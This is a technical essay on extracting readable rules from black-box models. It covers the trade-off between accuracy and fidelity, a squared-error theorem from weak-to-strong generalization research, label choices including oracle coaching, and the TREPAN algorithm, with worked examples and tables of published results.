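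Most real black boxes have errors of both kinds, which leaves less room for improvement than the error rate suggests. Suppose 6% of labels are random errors, and the black box is right on 90% of cases because it also gets the pattern wrong for some inputs. Those inputs must account for about 4.5% of cases. Rules that correct all of them reach an accuracy of 94% and a fidelity of 95.5%. No rules can be more accurate than that, since the remaining 6% of labels are unpredictable. The limit of 1 + a would allow accuracy and fidelity to add up to 1.90, but these rules reach only about 1.895, because some of their corrections fall on mislabelled cases and count as errors.

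"Random" here describes the labels, not the origin of the black box's errors. Overfitting starts from chance patterns in the training data, but the resulting mistakes are systematic because a trained network repeats them whenever the same inputs come up. That is why Towell and Shavlik's rules could remove some of them.

### Imitations that are closer to the truth

When the output is a number, such as a price or a probability, a surrogate can be slightly wrong on every case, so counting agreements no longer works. Bewley restates Zhou's two formulas with a general loss function, which measures how far apart two outputs are, and concludes that improving both scores is impossible "in general". An important exception arises under squared error, in which imitating the black box as closely as possible is certain to reduce its error.

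Write D(f, g) for the average squared difference between the outputs of two models f and g. Let y be the truth, b the black box and s the surrogate that comes closest to b among all the surrogates allowed. Two assumptions are necessary. The truth must itself be one of the allowed surrogates, and the set of allowed surrogates must be convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Straight-line formulas have this property, because the average of two lines is a line. The result is then:

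```
D(s, y) ≤ D(b, y) − D(s, b)
```

The best-fitting surrogate has a smaller error than the black box, by at least the squared distance between the two. The guaranteed improvement is therefore larger when the surrogate fits the black box less closely.

The proof takes a few lines. Write b − y as (b − s) + (s − y), square it and take the average, written E:

```
D(b, y) = D(b, s) + D(s, y) + 2·E[(b − s)(s − y)]
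```

The result follows if the last term isn't negative. To show this, move from s a small fraction t of the way towards y. By convexity, the new point is still an allowed surrogate, so it can't be closer to b than s is:

```
E[(b − s − t(y − s))²] ≥ E[(b − s)²]
```

Expanding the square, cancelling and dividing by t leaves t·E[(y − s)²] ≥ 2·E[(b − s)(y − s)]. The left side shrinks to zero as t does, so the right side can't be positive. Reversing the sign of y − s gives the term in question, which therefore can't be negative. Geometrically, s is the point of the set nearest to b, and the angle at s between b and y is at least a right angle, so the inequality is Pythagoras's theorem with "at least" in place of "equals".

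A small case makes it concrete. Take three equally common inputs and a truth that equals the input. The black box is right at both ends but gives 0.6 in the middle. The least-squares line through its outputs is the input plus 0.2:

| Input | Truth | Black box | Line fitted to the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The black box's average squared error is 0.12 and the line's is 0.04. The squared distance between them is 0.08, exactly equal to the reduction in error. The line was fitted without any true values. It is more accurate because a line can't bend to follow the black box's mistake, so fitting it spread the mistake thinly and removed most of it.

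The guarantee holds only for the mix of cases used to fit the surrogate. If all later cases came from the two ends, the black box would make no errors, but the line would still be off by 0.2 on each one.

### From the theorem to trained models

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved this result in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) to explain a finding about language models. Researchers had trained GPT-4 on answers from the much weaker GPT-2, and GPT-4 outperformed its teacher without ever having the true labels. The teacher, GPT-2, corresponds to the black box, and the student, GPT-4, to the surrogate. Charikar and colleagues call the squared distance between teacher and student the misfit.

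They tested the result on artificial tasks and on three datasets of molecular properties. They trained a small model on true labels, then used its labels to train a larger model further, changing only the final linear layer. In every test, the gain in accuracy was close to the misfit. In the experiment most relevant to rule extraction, they swapped the two models so that the more capable one taught the other. The misfit then measured how much accuracy the student had lost instead of how much it had gained.

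Rule extraction usually resembles the swapped version, because the black box can express patterns that short rules can't. The truth then lies outside the set of allowed surrogates, and the first assumption fails. What the surrogate leaves out may be error, as in the three-input example, or it may be knowledge. Rearranging the first equation of the proof separates the two possibilities, for any surrogate and any set:

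```
D(s, y) = D(b, y) − D(s, b) + 2·E[(b − s)(y − s)]
```

The last term is positive when the part of the black box that the surrogate fails to copy points towards the true values. If that term exceeds the misfit, imitation makes the predictions worse.

A simpler model can be the stronger one. When Charikar and colleagues cut the data for the first stage of training from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the two-layer network learned a better internal representation than the eight-layer one, so the weak and strong models switched roles without any deliberate swap. Where data are scarce, a simple set of rules may well be more accurate than the network it imitates.

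Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for when the truth is slightly outside the set of allowed surrogates and the student is trained on a limited sample. This version adds penalties to the guaranteed error. If the best allowed surrogate misses the truth by a squared distance ε, one penalty grows with the square root of ε, so a miss of 0.01 can add on the order of 0.1 to the error. The penalties for a limited sample shrink only with the fourth root of its size, so halving them takes sixteen times as many cases.

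These penalties can be large. On a dataset of molecular solubility, subtracting the misfit from one teacher's error gave −0.89, which is impossible for an error, and the student's real error was 1.39. The subtraction was still useful for ranking students. Charikar and colleagues proposed choosing the student with the lowest result, and this picked the best of eight students on two of the three molecular datasets. It did not on the third, although the general trend was in the right direction.

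### Why trees and rule lists fall outside the guarantee

Trees and rule lists break the convexity assumption. For example, one rule might output 1 when x1 is on and 0 otherwise, and another might do the same with x2. Their average outputs 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two inputs are on, so no rule that tests only one input can reproduce it. A larger tree could, but averaging two trees of that size may require a still larger one, and the same problem arises at any fixed size limit. If the rules must output a class, the average of "yes" and "no" isn't a possible output.

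If the set of allowed rules is not convex, the closest imitation can be much worse than the black box, even when the truth is one of those rules. In the earlier population, where x1 and x2 agree 80% of the time and the truth is x1, a black box that outputs 0.4 times x1 plus 0.6 times x2 has an average squared error of 0.072. Among rules that test one input and output 0 or 1, "x2" is the closest to the black box, at a squared distance of 0.032, against 0.072 for "x1", so choosing by fidelity selects "x2" over the true rule. If the theorem applied, the error of "x2" would be at most 0.04, but it is 0.2, nearly three times the black box's. If averages of the two rules were allowed, the best imitation would be the black box's own mixture, with the same error as the black box.

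Charikar and colleagues tried three non-convex sets, made by passing a linear formula through a curved or kinked function, and the gain still matched the misfit. This is only weak evidence that the same holds for trees, because the functions in those sets change gradually as one adjusts the numbers in the formula, whereas replacing x1 by x2 at the top of a tree changes it abruptly.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem by proving a similar inequality for Bregman divergences, a family of loss functions that includes squared error. This also lets them treat cross-entropy, the usual loss for models that output class probabilities. Because practical sets of models are usually not convex, they train a weighted average of k models from the set, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to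 1/√k.

In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments, k was usually 100. The student's loss was lower than the teacher's on all four text datasets and both image datasets, and it fell as the misfit grew. But the gain was smaller than the misfit, contrary to the inequality. They attribute much of this gap to a failure of the other assumption, that the truth is in the set of possible students, because even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss. The gain and misfit matched more closely when Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured both losses against the best available student instead of the truth.

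The remedy doesn't carry over well to rule extraction, because a weighted average of 100 trees is a forest, the kind of model that extraction is supposed to make readable.

A lower loss also does not guarantee more correct answers, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out. For example, a surrogate might raise the black box's probability for the true class from 0.10 to 0.40 on one case and lower it from 0.55 to 0.49 on another. The total cross-entropy falls by almost half, but if there are only two classes, the black box gets one case right and the surrogate gets neither. Anyone who judges rules by their share of correct answers therefore still needs to measure that share.

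*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the assumptions that the set is convex and that it contains the truth, which adds a term to the bound. If the set is convex, this term can't be positive, and the theorem of Charikar and colleagues follows. For trees, the term may be positive. In the mixture example, the corresponding term in the squared-error equation is 0.16, five times the misfit of 0.032.

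### Checking Eshbaugh's linear surrogates

Linear surrogates do form a convex set, so they are a good place to compare the theory with an experiment. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, made the same comparison on four datasets: the insurance costs from the earlier example, the strength of concrete, house values in California and an artificial curve, x·sin(x) with added noise. All the scores are R², so 1 minus the score is the squared error as a share of the variation in whatever the model is meant to predict:

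| Dataset | Surrogate's fidelity | Linear surrogate | Linear model fitted to the data | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance costs | 0.9186 | 0.7835 | 0.7836 | 0.8673 |
| Housing | 0.6968 | 0.5658 | 0.5758 | 0.7908 |
| Concrete | 0.6659 | 0.5821 | 0.5944 | 0.8588 |
| Artificial curve | −0.0105 | −0.0137 | −0.0080 | 0.9755 |

These figures come from Eshbaugh's results table. The paper's text gives the insurance surrogate a much lower accuracy, 0.6659, and concludes that a faithful surrogate did clearly worse than a linear model fitted to the data. The table and the text can't both be right, and the theory helps to decide between them.

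For exact least-squares fits on one population, the line fitted to the network minus the line fitted to the truth equals the line fitted to the network's errors. The surrogate's extra error compared with the direct model is therefore the part of the network's error that a linear formula could have predicted from the inputs. If the surrogate scored 0.6659, this part would be 0.7836 − 0.6659, or about 0.118, which is almost nine-tenths of the network's total error of 0.133. Fitting a line to the network's errors and subtracting it would then have raised the network's score from 0.87 to about 0.985. It would be surprising if training left such a simple error in place, and even more surprising if so few facts about a person could predict medical costs that well.

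Imperfect fits and separate test data make the calculation less exact, but probably not by as much as 0.12. On the artificial curve, both linear models scored slightly below zero, which can't happen when an exact fit is scored on the data it was fitted to. This suggests an error of around 0.01.

The lower figure, 0.6659, is almost certainly a copying error, because it matches the surrogate's fidelity on the concrete data to all four digits. Over five runs on the insurance data, the surrogate's accuracy averaged 0.7832, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. The lower figure should be set aside, along with the claim that imitating the network made the linear model much less accurate than fitting it directly to the data. The two linear models were equally good on insurance costs.

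The corrected figures fit the theory well. The linearly predictable part of the network's error is less than 1% of the total for insurance, about 5% for housing and about 9% for concrete. In all three cases the surrogate was slightly less accurate than the direct model. The theory requires this too, because on a whole population no linear surrogate can be more accurate than the line that best fits the truth. Similarly, the most accurate rules of a given form are by definition at least as accurate as any extracted rules of that form. Extraction can improve accuracy only because people have limited data and imperfect ways of searching for the best rules.

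Eshbaugh concludes that a network's predictive advantage often comes from the part of it that a linear model can't copy. For a well-trained network this is nearly a mathematical certainty. If the network's errors have almost no linear part, a linear surrogate fitted to the network is almost the same as a linear model fitted directly to the data, so any advantage the network has must come from its nonlinear part.

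On the housing data, an ordinary case, the surrogate captured about 70% of the variation in the network's outputs, but its accuracy was only 0.57, compared with 0.79 for the network and 0.58 for the direct model. On the insurance data, fidelity was 0.92, yet the surrogate still lost the network's entire advantage over the direct model. That advantage was only 0.08, so the 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate missed could account for all of it.

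## Choosing the labels the rules learn from

Any method that learns rules from examples needs a label for each training input. Take a borrower who defaulted although the black box put the chance of default at 30%. There are four ways to label this case:

- The true label is "default".
- The black-box label is "repay", because 30% is below one half.
- Both labels can go into the training data, each with its own weight.
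- The black box's probability of default, 0.3, can itself be the label.

Someone who wants rules that are faithful to the black box should usually train them on its labels. True labels are a less reliable choice for someone who wants accurate rules, because rules trained on black-box labels are sometimes more accurate.

### Why black-box labels can improve accuracy

*Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) gives the usual explanation. A properly trained black box has "smoothed out" irregularities in the data, so its outputs can be a better guide to the underlying pattern than the recorded examples. The black box usually has no more information than the rules could have had, but it uses the data more efficiently. A tree divides its training cases at every split, and the rule at the end of a branch takes its answer from the few cases left there. A forest or a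 neural network can draw on cases from across the data to estimate the same answer.

Suppose a rule covers a type of case that is "yes" 70% of the time, so "yes" is the best answer. By chance, most of the training cases of this type may still be "no", and a rule that follows the majority will then give the wrong answer:

| Training cases under the rule | Chance that most of them are "no" |
|---|---|
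| 5 | 16.3% |
| 15 | 5.0% |
| 25 | 1.7% |

The black box labels all these cases with the answer it has learned, so the rule is right if that answer is "yes" and wrong otherwise, however many cases there are. If black boxes get the best answer wrong for 5% of such groups, their labels are therefore better for rules that cover fewer than 15 training cases, and true labels are better for rules that cover more. This means black-box labels can help long, detailed sets of rules more than short ones, whose rules each cover many cases.

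A black box can also label inputs that have no recorded outcome, so the rule learner can have more training examples. Zhou and Jiang (2004) use both advantages in *NeC4.5*. They train an ensemble of neural networks, replace the label of every training example with the ensemble's output, and use the ensemble to generate some extra examples. C4.5 then grows a tree from the new data, so the true labels affect the tree only through the ensemble.

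*Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, 2008) also combines relabelling with new examples. On an artificial problem based on a sine curve, the fidelity and accuracy of Dancey's trees both rose as he added new examples. On 16 real datasets, his algorithms could extract trees more accurate than those grown directly from the data.

Extra black-box labels remove only the errors that come from having too few cases. With enough labels, a perfect search would find the rules that imitate the black box as closely as their form allows. The theorem about squared error doesn't cover trees and rule lists, and nothing guarantees that their closest imitation is nearer the truth than the black box is.

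### When black-box labels pass on errors

Extracting rules from two black boxes trained on the same data shows how much depends on the quality of the labels. Johansson, König and Niklasson (2004), in *The Truth is in There*, did this with G-REX, a program that evolves rules by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates. The task was to predict, four weeks ahead, whether a make of car would have a good week for public awareness, given the money spent on advertising and the make's recent results. One black box averaged eleven neural networks, and the other was a set of boosted decision trees. There were four makes and two measures of awareness, with 100 weeks of training data and 50 weeks of test data. The average shares of correct answers were:

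| Model | First make that people name | Any make that people name |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 82% | 84% |
| Rules extracted from the networks | 85% | 84% |
| Boosted trees | 67% | 77% |
| Rules extracted from the boosted trees | 68% | 73% |
| Single tree fitted to the true labels | 62% | 70% |

The two sets of extracted rules came from the same program and had the same form. They differed only in the labels they learned from, yet their accuracies were 17 and 11 percentage points apart. On average, the rules' accuracy was within about four points of that of the black box they came from, whether the black box was good or bad.

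The rules from the networks were also much more accurate than the single tree. For Hyundai, on the first measure, the extracted rules were right in 94% of weeks, the networks in 74% and the single tree in 34%. The labels may not be the only reason for the rules' lead over the tree, because G-REX searches for a whole rule at once, while the program that grew the tree chooses one split at a time. König, Johansson and Niklasson (2008), in *Using Genetic Programming to Increase Rule Quality*, tested the effect of the search by running G-REX on true labels. Over 13 datasets, its rules were right on 81.1% of cases on average, against 80.2% for a standard tree program, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the search alone probably explains little of the large lead on the advertising data. That lead is also uncertain because the test periods were short.

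Black-box labels are also of little use if the black box has memorised its training data. Its labels for the training cases then match the recorded ones, including any errors, so relabelling changes almost nothing. Someone who wants to replace the black box can avoid this by splitting the data into parts and labelling each part with a model trained on the others. This method would not suit an auditor, who needs labels from the specific model being audited.

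When the two labels differ, either one may be wrong about the underlying pattern. Suppose a clerk records 10% of outcomes wrongly, and the black box gets the pattern wrong on 5% of cases, independently of the clerk. Out of 1,000 cases, the labels will differ on 95 because only the clerk is wrong and on 45 because only the black box is wrong. The black-box label is therefore correct on 68% of the cases where the labels differ. If the clerk's error rate were 2%, the counts would be 19 and 49, and the recorded label would be correct on 72% of such cases.

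When a case's recorded label and black-box label disagree, the black-box label is more likely to be correct if recording errors are more common than the black box's own errors and the two kinds of error are independent. The black box's measured accuracy doesn't show which kind is more common, because both affect it. In the first example, the black box is right about the pattern on 95% of cases but agrees with the records on only 86%.

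### Weighting accuracy against fidelity

Someone who wants both accuracy and fidelity can combine them in a single goal and look for the rules that maximise it:

```
α · accuracy + (1 − α) · fidelity
```

The weight α ranges from 0, where the goal is fidelity alone, to 1, where it is accuracy alone.

With two possible answers, this goal is simpler than it looks. On an undisputed case the two labels are the same, so the rules earn α + (1 − α) = 1 for giving that label and nothing for giving the other. On a disputed case the rules must match one label or the other. They earn α for the true label and 1 − α for the black-box label, a difference of 2α − 1. Ignoring a constant that is the same for all rules, the goal is to maximise:

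```
(undisputed cases that the rules get right)
+ (2α − 1) · (disputed cases on which the rules give the true label)
```

Giving accuracy and fidelity equal weight (α = 0.5) amounts to deleting every disputed case and training on the rest. When α is above 0.5, the rules learn from the true label of each disputed case with a weight of 2α − 1, so at α = 0.6 a disputed case counts a fifth as much as an undisputed one. When α is below 0.5, they learn from the black box's label with a weight of 1 − 2α.

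Ten loan applicants, numbered from the lowest income to the highest, show the effect:

| Applicants | True label | Black-box label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | default | default |
| 3, 4, 5 | repay | default |
| 6 | default | default |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | repay | repay |

Suppose the rule must have the form "predict repayment if income is at least this much". Setting the limit at applicant 7's income copies the black box perfectly, giving a fidelity of 1 and an accuracy of 0.7. Setting it at applicant 3's income gets all three disputed cases right but applicant 6 wrong, giving a fidelity of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.9. No other limit gives the highest weighted average of fidelity and accuracy, whatever the weights.

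| α | Weight of a disputed case | Score of limit at 7 | Score of limit at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 towards the truth | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 towards the truth | 0.775 | 0.825 |
| 1 | 1 towards the truth | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Moving the limit from 7 to 3 gains three disputed cases and loses one undisputed case, so it is worthwhile only when 3(2α − 1) is greater than 1, that is, when α is above two-thirds. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore leaves the rule unchanged, even though it puts more weight on accuracy. Once α passes two-thirds, the rule jumps to the other extreme, with a limit of 3.

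An equal weighting may also leave rules tied. In the earlier example, where the truth was x1 and the black box used x2, the rules "x1", "x2" and "x1 and x2" all score 0.9 at α = 0.5. All three are perfect on the undisputed cases and differ only on the disputed ones, where either prediction earns the same score.

The cancellation is exact only with two possible answers. With three or more, the goal still penalises an answer that matches neither label, even at α = 0.5.

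Tree-growing programs don't reproduce the cancellation exactly either. One way to train on both labels is to enter every case twice, once with each label. A group of four undisputed "yes" cases and two disputed ones then has ten "yes" entries and two "no" entries. Because the group is mixed, the program may split it further. Without the disputed cases, the group would contain only "yes" entries, and the program would stop splitting it.

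G-REX is well suited to a weighted goal because its users can choose the score by which it ranks candidate rules. Johansson and colleagues note that this score could include fidelity, accuracy on separate validation data and compactness. In their own experiments, though, they used fidelity with a penalty for length. König and colleagues used accuracy in the same way:

```
score = 100 · (share of training cases right) − 0.05 · (length of the rule)
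```

Length is the number of elements in the rule, so the formula penalizes twenty extra elements as much as the loss of one percentage point of accuracy. If the training labels came from a black box, the same formula would measure fidelity instead. Both versions balance agreement with the labels against the size of the rule, not accuracy against fidelity. In his thesis, Johansson likewise describes the key quality of G-REX as explicit control over the trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility. A user who wanted the weighted goal would only have to change how much each disputed case counts.

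### Why the best weight for accuracy may be below 1

The parameter α looks like a statement of how much someone cares about accuracy, but a person who cares about nothing else may still do best with an α well below 1. This is easiest to see with numerical outputs and squared error. Let y be the true value for a case, b the black box's output and r the output of the rules. Then:

```
α(r − y)² + (1 − α)(r − b)² = (r − m)² + α(1 − α)(y − b)²
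where m = αy + (1 − α)b
```

The last term doesn't depend on the rules, so optimizing the weighted objective is the same as training on the blended label m. At α = 0.5, m is the average of the two labels, and they no longer cancel.

Now suppose a rule covers n training cases with the same true average and gives the mean of their blended labels as its output. The recorded values scatter around the true average with variance σ², while the black box misses it by β on every case. If the black box's error is independent of the scatter in these cases, the rule's expected squared error is:

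```
α²σ²/n + (1 − α)²β²
```

The first part comes from noise in the true labels and the second from the black box's error. The total is smallest when:

```
α = β² / (β² + σ²/n)
```

With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, σ² is 0.21 for the group that is "yes" 70% of the time. If the black box's probability is off by 0.1, the best α is 0.19 when the rule covers five training cases, 0.5 when it covers 21 and 0.83 when it covers 100. The black box should get about four-fifths of the weight when there are five cases, even if accuracy is the only aim.

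Nobody knows β in advance, and it varies between groups. Someone who wants accurate rules can tune α by training with several values and comparing the results on held-out true labels. An auditor has less reason to tune α, because any positive weight on the true labels encourages rules that hide the black box's mistakes.

### Oracle coaching

Johansson and Niklasson, who developed G-REX, also tested combinations of true and black-box labels in *Evolving decision trees using oracle guides* (2009). They evolved decision trees on 26 datasets and compared seven ways of combining the original training data with cases labelled by the black box, an ensemble of neural networks they call the oracle. Trees evolved from the training data alone had the worst test accuracy, and two of the set-ups that used the oracle were significantly better.

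Some of the cases labelled by the oracle were test cases, and this became the basis of a technique called oracle coaching. It applies when the inputs of the cases to be predicted are already available, as when a bank has a batch of applications waiting. It works in three steps:

1. Train a strong model, the oracle, on past cases with known outcomes.
2. Use the oracle to label the waiting cases, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.
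3. Train a readable model on those labelled cases, with or without the past cases and their true labels.

Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2012) tested coaching on 30 datasets. Their oracles were random forests and ensembles of radial basis function networks, a type of neural network, and their readable models were decision trees and rule lists. Coaching significantly improved accuracy compared with using the training data alone, across the different oracles and readable models. It also improved the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

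Adding the past cases with their true labels gave significantly better results than using the oracle's labels alone, and changing the relative weights of the two sources could improve the results further. The formula for α suggests the same, since the true labels are noisy and the oracle's errors are systematic, so a mixture can work better than either source alone. But the formula fits oracle coaching only loosely, because each case there has one label, and true labels and oracle labels can conflict only when similar cases appear in both sets.

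*One Tree to Explain Them All* (Johansson, Sonstrod and Lofstrom, 2011) reports a companion experiment, again on 30 datasets, that used a random forest to coach single decision trees. The trees were as accurate as the forest on the test cases, although they did not copy it perfectly. Most were compact enough to read. Evolved trees were more accurate than trees from the standard program J48, but slightly larger.

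This result helps to explain another finding from the 2012 experiments. Johansson and colleagues analysed the fidelity of the coached models and concluded that a better oracle could be expected to improve accuracy, but that higher fidelity could not. If there are two possible answers and the rules are exactly as accurate as the oracle, the rules correct the oracle in half of their disagreements and make new mistakes in the other half. Removing disagreements at random would then raise fidelity without changing accuracy. A better oracle would raise the rules' accuracy directly.

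Someone who wants to replace the black box will therefore probably gain more from improving the oracle than from copying it more closely. This doesn't apply to rules that are much less accurate than their black box, because most of their disagreements with it are new mistakes.

Oracle coaching is legitimate because it uses only the inputs of the waiting cases, not their outcomes, but the accuracy it achieves is specific to that batch. *Interpretable and specialized conformal predictors* (Johansson, Löfström and colleagues, 2019) describes the coached models as optimised for a specific test set. A lender that builds new rules for each month's applications can use the technique as tested. One that wants to keep the same rules for several years would have to measure their accuracy on later applicants, and the published gains might not last.

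Using the waiting cases also complicates statistical guarantees. Conformal prediction uses separate calibration cases to give each new case a set of possible labels, and it limits how often the set omits the true one. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the waiting cases to be interchangeable. A coached tree could violate this requirement because it has learned from the inputs of the waiting cases but not from those of the calibration cases. Johansson and colleagues designed set-ups that keep the guarantee by treating both groups alike. In their tests, the more accurate coached trees also produced smaller, and therefore more informative, label sets.

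### Using the black box's probabilities

A black-box label hides how sure the black box was. Suppose a rule covers five cases, and the black box gives these probabilities of "yes":

```
0.55   0.55   0.55   0.05   0.05
```

The black box labels three of the five cases "yes" and two "no", so a rule trained on those labels predicts "yes" and matches the black box on three cases. But the average probability of "yes" is only 0.35, so a rule trained on the probabilities predicts "no" and matches on two.

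If the probabilities are well calibrated, cases given a 35% chance of "yes" turn out to be "yes" 35% of the time. A rule that answers "no" will then be right on 65% of these cases, and a rule that answers "yes" on only 35%. The "no" rule is less faithful to the black box but much more accurate, and the black box's own outputs are enough to show this.

Training rules on a black box's labels or on its probabilities can therefore decide whether they score better on fidelity or accuracy. Training on the labels suits fidelity as Zhou defines it, while training on calibrated probabilities suits accuracy, because the average probability of an answer is the share of cases in which it should be right. An auditor may also want the probabilities, since they can describe the black box more fully than its labels do, but should then score the rules on how closely they match the probabilities.

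All of this depends on how well the black box is calibrated. If it were overconfident and gave 0.95 instead of 0.55, the average would rise to 0.59 and both rules would predict "yes". When a black box gives almost every case a probability near 0 or 1, training on probabilities is nearly the same as training on labels.

The type of label also changes what the rules' own probabilities mean. A decision tree usually estimates its confidence from the training cases that end up in the same leaf, the group at the end of a branch. If eight of the ten cases there are labeled "yes", the estimate is 80%. Johansson and colleagues point out that if the labels came from a black box, this is the chance that the black box would predict "yes", not the chance that "yes" is true.

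In their case study, they trained a neural network on 12,665 molecules to predict which ones block a liver enzyme that helps break down drugs, then extracted a decision tree from it. The network was right on 76.4% of molecules and the tree on 71.8%. Parts of the tree matched the network with near certainty. A chemist who read that level of agreement as the chance that a molecule blocks the enzyme would be far too confident, because the network itself is wrong on almost a quarter of the molecules.

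### The same tree trained on two kinds of label

Most comparisons of extracted and directly fitted rules change several things at once. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) include two trees that differ only in the labels they were trained on. They mainly compared 12 ways of turning a random forest into a simpler model, using 11 simulations and 67 real datasets. Nine of the methods learn from the forest's predictions, and one of these, OC-CART, grows a single tree. For reference, they also grew a tree from the true outcomes with the same program and settings. Both trees could use every input, and each leaf had to contain at least 10% of the training cases.

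Neither the forest's predictions nor the true outcomes were consistently better as labels in two of the three classification simulations by Mairhöfer and colleagues. Both simulations involved recognising a digit from a faulty seven-segment display, with 200 training cases. The researchers measured predictive performance with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and here gives each digit equal weight. In the plain version, the tree trained on forest predictions ranked second and the tree trained on true outcomes ranked third. When they added 17 irrelevant inputs, the two trees swapped places. The best method in both versions was CTree, which also learned from the forest's predictions but chose its splits by statistical tests.

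The tree trained on true outcomes even agreed with the forest more closely than any other method did on the version with irrelevant inputs. Learning from a model's predictions therefore does not guarantee the highest fidelity to that model on new cases. The simulations with numerical outcomes turned out more as one would expect, with the tree trained on true outcomes generally following the forest poorly. That tree also predicted best in a simulation with a few large effects, where a small tree could find the pattern without the forest's predictions.

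The minimum leaf size may be one reason the difference is small. It limits each tree to ten leaves, and even with 200 training cases each leaf contains at least 20. Noise in the true labels then largely averages out, at least when there are only a few possible answers, so the forest has little left to smooth. Larger trees with fewer cases per leaf might gain more from forest labels. The results are also given as ranks, so a first place may reflect only a tiny lead.

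This comparison is easy to repeat on a new problem because these two trees took the least computing time of all the methods. Someone choosing labels can grow both trees and measure their accuracy and fidelity on the same held-out cases.

inTrees takes its rules' conditions from the forest's own trees but uses the true outcomes to choose each rule's answer and to select rules with few errors. On the real classification datasets, it had the best average rank for predictive performance. More surprisingly, it also had the best average rank for agreement with the forest, ahead of CTree and OC-CART, which had been trained on the forest's predictions.

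Part of the explanation is that two accurate models must agree on many cases. If each is right on 90%, they agree on at least 80%. The forest also supplies useful combinations of conditions. In one simulation where inTrees gave the best predictions, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two inputs was on, so neither input was informative alone. A program that chooses one split at a time has trouble finding such a pattern, but a path through one of the forest's trees may already contain both inputs.

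inTrees differs from the other methods in the form of its rules and the source of its conditions as well as in its labels, so its success doesn't show that true labels are generally better for fidelity. It was among the worst methods at predicting numerical outcomes. An auditor should be wary of its high rank for agreement with the forest in classification, because selecting rules by their errors on true outcomes favours rules that correct the forest's mistakes.

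## Choosing the inputs to query and the number of rules

A program that learns rules from a black box's labels can raise the rules' fidelity in two main ways, by querying more inputs or by allowing more rules. More queries help it find the best rules of a given size. If those rules still differ from the black box, only more rules or more flexible conditions can remove the difference.

Suppose a black box uses two inputs, x1 and x2, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" when their sum is more than 1. The line between "yes" and "no" is slanted, but an ordinary rule compares one input at a time with a fixed number, so the rules can follow the line only in steps. Cut the range of x1 into k equal strips and write one rule per strip, with the best cut-off for x2. Each strip then contains two small triangles of disagreement with an area of 1/(8k²) each, which makes 1/(4k) in total:

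| Rules | Fidelity | Possible accuracy if the black box is right on 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 85% to 95% |
| 25 | 99% | 89% to 91% |
| 250 | 99.9% | 89.9% to 90.1% |

Cutting the disagreement to a tenth takes ten times as many rules, no matter how many queries one makes. The last column applies the earlier limit that the rules' accuracy can differ from the black box's by at most the share of cases on which they disagree. As the rules get closer to copying the black box exactly, their accuracy approaches its accuracy, whether it started out lower or higher.

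### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), designed TREPAN to overcome the shortage of training cases near the bottom of an ordinary decision tree. Their heart-disease data covered 303 patients, so five even splits in a row would leave about nine in each group. The trained network can label as many extra inputs as TREPAN needs.

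TREPAN first replaces the true label of every training case with the network's label. It then grows the tree one node at a time, a node being a point in the tree that either splits the cases or gives a final answer. Craven describes the steps in detail:

1. **Generate inputs that reach the node.** An input must satisfy every condition on the path down to the node. TREPAN models the values of each input separately, using the training cases that reach the node. If those cases don't differ significantly from the ones higher up, it uses the model from higher up, which rests on more data.
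2. **Query the network.** TREPAN labels generated inputs until the node has a minimum number of labelled cases, real and generated together.
3. **Choose which node to expand.** The score for each node is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 95% fidelity, scores 0.02. A node that 10% reach, with 70% fidelity, scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first.
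4. **Split the node.** TREPAN finds the single yes/no condition that best separates the network's labels, then tries to extend it into a test of the form "at least M of these N conditions". It keeps an extension only if it divides the cases significantly differently.
5. **Decide whether to stop.** A branch is finished when all its labels are the same and there are enough of them. The whole tree is finished when it reaches a size limit set by the user.

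For the stopping test, Craven derives the number of identical labels needed to conclude that at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs at the node get the same answer:

```
n = z²(1 − ε) / ε
```

Here z depends on the risk of error one accepts. If ε and the risk are both 5%, z is 1.645 and n is 52.

### TREPAN compared with trees learned from the data

In his thesis, Craven compared TREPAN with two programs that learn trees from the true labels. One was C4.5. The other, ID2-of-3+, uses the same M-of-N tests as TREPAN, so it helps to show whether an advantage over C4.5 comes from the form of the tests or from the network. The figures are percentages of test cases:

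| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 91.0 |
| Gene starts | 90.6 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 89.3 |
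| Party from voting record | 92.2 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 96.8 |

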